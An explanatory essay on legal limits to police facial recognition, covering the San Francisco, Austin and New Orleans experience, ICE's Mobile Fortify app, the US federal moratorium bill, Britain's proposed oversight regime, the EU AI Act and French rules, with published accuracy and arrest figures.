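Websites can protect new pictures without Clearview's cooperation by requiring a login to view them. According to evidence from 2022, Clearview's programs also could not copy pictures from Snapchat or TikTok for technical reasons. Neither barrier removes the copies Clearview already has.

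## Bans and limits on police use

A government can restrict its own police's use of face search, even though European regulators have not managed to make Clearview AI delete its pictures. On 14 May 2019, San Francisco became the first large US city to do this when its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban the use of facial recognition by city departments, including the police.

The ordinance forbids departments to obtain, keep, access or use the technology. It also forbids them to use information that comes from it, because a police force without its own software can ask another agency to run a face search.

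The ban does not cover private businesses, residents or federal agencies, which control security at the city's airport. A department does not break the law by receiving a result it did not ask for, as long as it records the event. The original wording also covered phones that unlock with a face, so the supervisors amended it in late 2019. Departments may now own such phones, but staff may not use that feature.

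### How officers got around local bans

In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a gun case in which a regional intelligence centre had run a face search on a suspect's picture from a police bulletin. The San Francisco police said they had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. If so, the exception for unrequested results may have covered them. But an officer who sends a picture to agencies that have the software can expect that one of them might run a search.

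The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had also directly asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department. In Texas, police in Leander ran at least 13 searches for officers in neighbouring Austin, which adopted its ban in 2020.

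These figures are minimums because they include only recorded requests. Even so, they are tiny compared with the thousands of searches some large police forces run each year. The bans probably stopped routine use, but not officers who were willing to ask a neighbouring force.

### Repeals and warrant rules

In June 2020, Senator Edward Markey and his colleagues announced a federal bill to ban police use of facial recognition. A handful of US cities already had bans, according to Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020). Microsoft had said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law, Amazon had begun a one-year pause in sales, and IBM had left the business. Boston, Portland (Oregon) and Minneapolis adopted bans over the following months. Portland's also applies to private businesses in places open to the public.

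Some states have chosen conditions instead of a complete ban, and Virginia has tried both.

| State | Main rule for police |
|---|---|
| Vermont | A ban since 2020, with a later exception for cases of child sexual exploitation |
| Washington | A warrant for live identification or continuous tracking, except in emergencies |
| Massachusetts | A court order for most searches |
| Maine | A ban on most uses, but searches allowed with probable cause in serious cases |
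| Virginia | A near-ban on local police use in 2021, replaced in 2022 by a list of permitted uses |
| Montana | A warrant for most searches |
| Maryland | Searches only for listed crimes, and no arrest based on a match alone |

Virginia's 2022 law requires police to use software that finds the right person at least 98% of the time in NIST's tests. This limits misses but not false matches, the errors that lead to wrongful arrests. Maryland's requirement for independent evidence does more to protect innocent people.

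New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022 for violent crimes, during a rise in murders. Officers had to send each request to a state centre and report on the results. Politico reviewed about a year of these records and counted 15 searches. Six produced a match, three of those matches were wrong, and police made one arrest.

In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that, despite the new rules, a private camera network called Project NOLA had been scanning faces in the street for about two years and sending alerts to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests but bypassed the state centre and did not appear in the department's reports to the city council. The police chief had paused them shortly before the article came out.

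### Mobile Fortify

City and state rules do not bind federal officers. An immigration officer in San Francisco can therefore do what a city police officer cannot.

In June 2025 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone in the street, and the app searches for the face in government galleries, which include border officers' photos of travellers. The galleries hold about 200 million images, according to internal documents. If the app finds a match, it can display the person's name, birth date, nationality and immigration record.

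Clearview's gallery is much larger than Mobile Fortify's, but its users have to work out a person's name from web pages. Mobile Fortify searches pictures that the government has already linked to identities, so it can name someone immediately. People who have never posted a photograph online can still be in its gallery if they have crossed the border.

EPIC (2026) objects that ICE does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years. The people scanned include US citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that federal officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

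The main danger is that officers treat a match as proof. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told his staff that a match was a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. He said officers could disregard even a birth certificate. 404 Media reported that in one Oregon case the app returned two different names for the same woman.

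With 200 million images, even a false match rate of one in a billion would give a citizen who is not in the gallery about an 18% chance of at least one false match (1 − e^−0.2), if the comparisons are independent. ICE has not published a false match rate for photographs that officers take in the street.

Supporters of the app can point out that immigration officers often meet people who carry no documents or give a false name, and that a quick search may spare someone a trip to a detention centre. This is a reasonable argument for using a match to clear someone, but not for trusting a match over a birth certificate.

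A group of senators asked ICE to stop using the app and to answer their questions by 2 October 2025, according to the Office of Sen. Jeff Merkley (2025). ICE did not stop, and in February 2026 some of the senators introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban facial recognition by ICE and Customs and Border Protection. The agencies would also have to delete the data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

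### The federal moratorium bill

On 25 September 2026 Markey and four other Democrats reintroduced a broader proposal, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), it would bar all federal agencies from using systems that identify people by their face, voice, gait or other permanent physical characteristics. Only a later act of Congress could lift the ban.

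The bill would also bar federal money for such systems and keep unlawfully obtained results out of court. People whose biometrics an agency used unlawfully could sue, and so could state attorneys general.

The US Congress' *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023), an earlier version, shows in detail how such a moratorium could work. It covers searches of recordings and photographs as well as live scanning. It also forbids agencies to use information from a system that someone else operates, which would prevent the kind of workaround officers used in San Francisco and Austin. It exempts fingerprints and palm prints, and would allow NIST to continue its tests.

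To allow a use, Congress would have to name the agencies, the type of biometric and the purposes; general permission to investigate crime would not be enough. Congress would also have to set minimum accuracy rates, rules for storing data, and protections for free speech and fair trials.

The 2023 text applies at airports and border crossings and has no explicit exception for one-to-one checks, so it could stop a border officer from using software to compare a traveller's face with their passport photo unless Congress authorised that too. San Francisco had a similar problem with phones, and a narrower definition would avoid it.

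Congress cannot order states to ban a police tool, but it can attach conditions to grants. Under the 2023 version of the bill, a state or city would lose Byrne grants, which help pay for state and local policing, unless it followed a law or policy "substantially similar" to the federal prohibition. Maryland's law would probably not qualify, because it permits searches under conditions. IANS reports that the 2026 bill also links certain grants to similar moratoriums.

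The bill's chances are poor. Its announced sponsors and cosponsors are all Democrats, and they would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The first version, from 2020, never left committee, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021). The 2021 version also died in committee, Gizmodo (2023) reported. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) lists no progress for the 2023 version after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

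The sponsors argue that facial recognition can be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black, Brown and Asian people than white men. NIST found differences of that size in 2019, but not in some of the most accurate algorithms, so this argument would weaken if agencies bought only the best software. Markey argues that ICE uses the technology to track and intimidate communities. Better software would not weaken that argument, because a more accurate system would also be better at tracking people.

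### Britain's plan for permission with oversight

British police use facial recognition widely, though no law was written specifically for it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Police forces responded by writing more detailed policies and continued to use the technology.

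On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would put the technology on a clearer legal footing. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Police use must be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers scan an area only when they believe wanted people could be there.
- Independent testers must check the software for bias by age, sex and race.
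- A new watchdog will oversee the police and advise on standards. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
- Police will have to follow a legal code of practice, and shops and other businesses will get a separate one.

The watchdog would replace a confusing arrangement. The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists at least seven bodies that share oversight of these technologies, including a forensic regulator, the police inspectorate and the ICO. The ICO (2026) supported clearer rules but warned that the watchdog and existing regulators might interpret the law differently, so it asked for a legal duty to consult.

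William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said it left open how the law would define necessity and proportionality, how anyone would enforce the code for businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet presented to Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

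How much the plan restricts police will depend on these details. In a city of nine million people, officers can nearly always believe that a wanted person is nearby. The rule would restrict police more if they had to name the people they expected to find and explain why.

The announcement's example also does not fit the rule easily. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were apparently not wanted for anything. Checking on them may be worthwhile, but it is a different purpose from finding wanted people, and the law should state whether it is allowed.

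### Searches of recorded images and handheld scans

The November announcement has less detail on retrospective searches. The Home Office promises police a new algorithm in 2027, which it describes as highly accurate and without bias. The software police were using produced false positives far more often for Black and Asian people at one of its settings.

Limits on police use can also cover which galleries police may search. In a letter, the Home Office (2024) said police could request searches of passport photographs only on a limited basis, for the most serious investigations. Routine searches would cover tens of millions of people who have never been arrested. The government's consultation asked about such searches, how serious a crime should be to justify using facial recognition, and who should authorise its use, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework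 for police use*. The code of practice could settle these points, but a later government could change a code more easily than a law.

Police have meanwhile continued to expand their use of facial recognition, and the government spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office promised to respond within 12 weeks. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the response took 38 weeks.

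In November 2026, 100 London officers began testing handheld facial recognition, which is used in a similar way to Mobile Fortify. Big Brother Watch (2026) warned that the technology could turn people into "walking ID cards" in Britain, where they generally do not have to tell the police who they are. It found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of handheld scans in South Wales but only 7% of the population. Police therefore scanned them roughly four times as often per person as everyone else. Officers choose whom to scan, so this disparity does not show that the software was biased, and better software would not correct it.

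Scotland already has a commissioner and a statutory code for police biometrics, although its police had not used live facial recognition when the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* appeared. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reported that the Scottish government intends to make sure any use is lawful before it starts.

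### What London's police have published

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, published a year of results from live facial recognition, for September 2024 to September 2025.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

The system gave a false alert for about one face in 315,000, which describes the risk to a passer-by. For an officer who has just received an alert, the more useful figure is the share of alerts that were false, which was 10 of 2,077, or 0.5%. If each watchlist held 10,000 faces, the system made about 31 billion comparisons, with a false match rate of around one in three billion.

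This record is far better than the US cases of wrongful arrest might suggest. The software searches for a limited number of people whose police portraits are usually clear, and an officer can compare the person with the portrait before acting. A false alert can still lead to a frightening stop. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and the result also depends on who walked past and who was on the watchlists, but it is a reason to keep checking for bias.

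The police scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a scan harms someone whose template is deleted almost at once. The figures do not show how many wanted people walked past undetected, how many arrests led to convictions, or how many arrests the police would have made anyway.

### The EU's limits on live use

The EU's AI Act starts from a prohibition. Since February 2025 police in the EU may not use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

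- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the country must first pass its own law allowing the use, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each deployment. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours and stop if they are refused. The civil rights group Liberty wants Britain to copy this procedure.

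The Act allows police to look only for specifically targeted people, so a London-style deployment, with a long watchlist of people wanted for many kinds of offence, would be hard to justify.

The Act's rules for recorded images are looser and do not yet apply. Police will generally need approval within 48 hours of a search for a particular suspect, but not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence linked to the crime. That exception probably covers many ordinary searches, including those that use a still from a shop camera. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned Britain against copying the Act, because its safeguards are vague at best and police could get around them in many situations.

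### Restricted cameras and open records in France

France keeps cameras separate from police records. Article 10 of its 19 May 2023 law on the 2024 Olympics allowed a trial of camera software that detects events such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. The software may not use facial recognition or process any biometric data. A new law extends this restriction until the end of 2030, according to *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

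In France, article R. 40-26 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allows the national police records system, TAJ, to store photographs suitable for facial recognition. Officers can take a still from a street camera and search for the face in TAJ. The country's highest administrative court upheld this in 2022, reasoning that police could not realistically compare so many pictures by hand and that the law allowed searches only when absolutely necessary.

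CaraComp reports, citing parliamentary figures at second hand, that police made about a million such searches in 2024, up from 375,000 in 2019. If those figures are right, the "absolutely necessary" requirement has not limited searches much. A ministry circular also forbids face searches during ordinary identity checks, but French campaigners say officers widely ignore it.

The French rules prevent police from scanning everyone who walks past a camera. They give much less protection to people a camera has already recorded, because officers can decide later to identify them.

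### Ban, moratorium or permit

Supporters of a ban argue that the main danger comes from the technology working as intended. A government that can name anyone on camera can find out who attended a protest or visited a clinic, and people may stay away if they expect this. A ban is also easier to check than a list of conditions, because any search violates it. Its main drawback is that police lose good leads, including some that would identify victims.

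A moratorium puts the burden of acting on the legislature. CDT's *Recognizing the Threats* (2021) supported one until Congress could agree on comprehensive rules. This would stop agencies from establishing a practice before anyone had debated it, as agencies did in Britain and with Mobile Fortify. But if legislators never agree, a moratorium becomes a ban unless it has an end date, in which case it can expire. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and the state did not replace it.

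Supporters of a permit system think police uses of facial recognition differ too much for one rule. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) proposed a law with general safeguards, more detailed rules for each use, and stricter approval for the more intrusive uses. The rules for finding an abducted child could then differ from those for scanning a shopping street. In the United States, a 2022 bill led by Representative Ted Lieu would have required police to get a warrant before using facial recognition.

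A permit system depends on officers recording what they do and on someone outside the police reading the records. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* argued that British police had expanded live scanning and put children on watchlists while the rules were still under discussion. A regulator set up after the cameras are already in use may find it hard to have them removed.

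There is limited evidence that any of these approaches changes police conduct. The San Francisco and Austin records suggest that bans reduce searches but do not stop them entirely. New Orleans recorded few searches under its permit rules, but officers received far more alerts from a private network. Detroit's record since 2023 is encouraging but short. The federal moratorium has never taken effect.

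Evidence that facial recognition reduces crime is weaker still. Johnson and colleagues' *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024) compared 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020 and associated the technology with lower rates of serious violence and murder. It tracked changes in cities that adopted the technology at different dates, which is better than a single before-and-after figure. But police forces often buy several technologies at once, which makes the effect of any one hard to isolate, and it is hard to see how a city that runs only a few searches a year could reduce its murder rate that way.

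In Croydon, south London, police made 173 arrests during a six-month trial of fixed cameras that ended in March 2026. The Home Office reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. It gives no figures for a comparable area without cameras. If crime had fallen by 8% in similar areas, the cameras could account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of the drop. Some offenders may also have moved a few streets away.

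The government could find out more with the vans it has just paid for by randomly choosing which of several similar town centres get them first, then comparing crime, stops and false alerts there with those in the centres still waiting.
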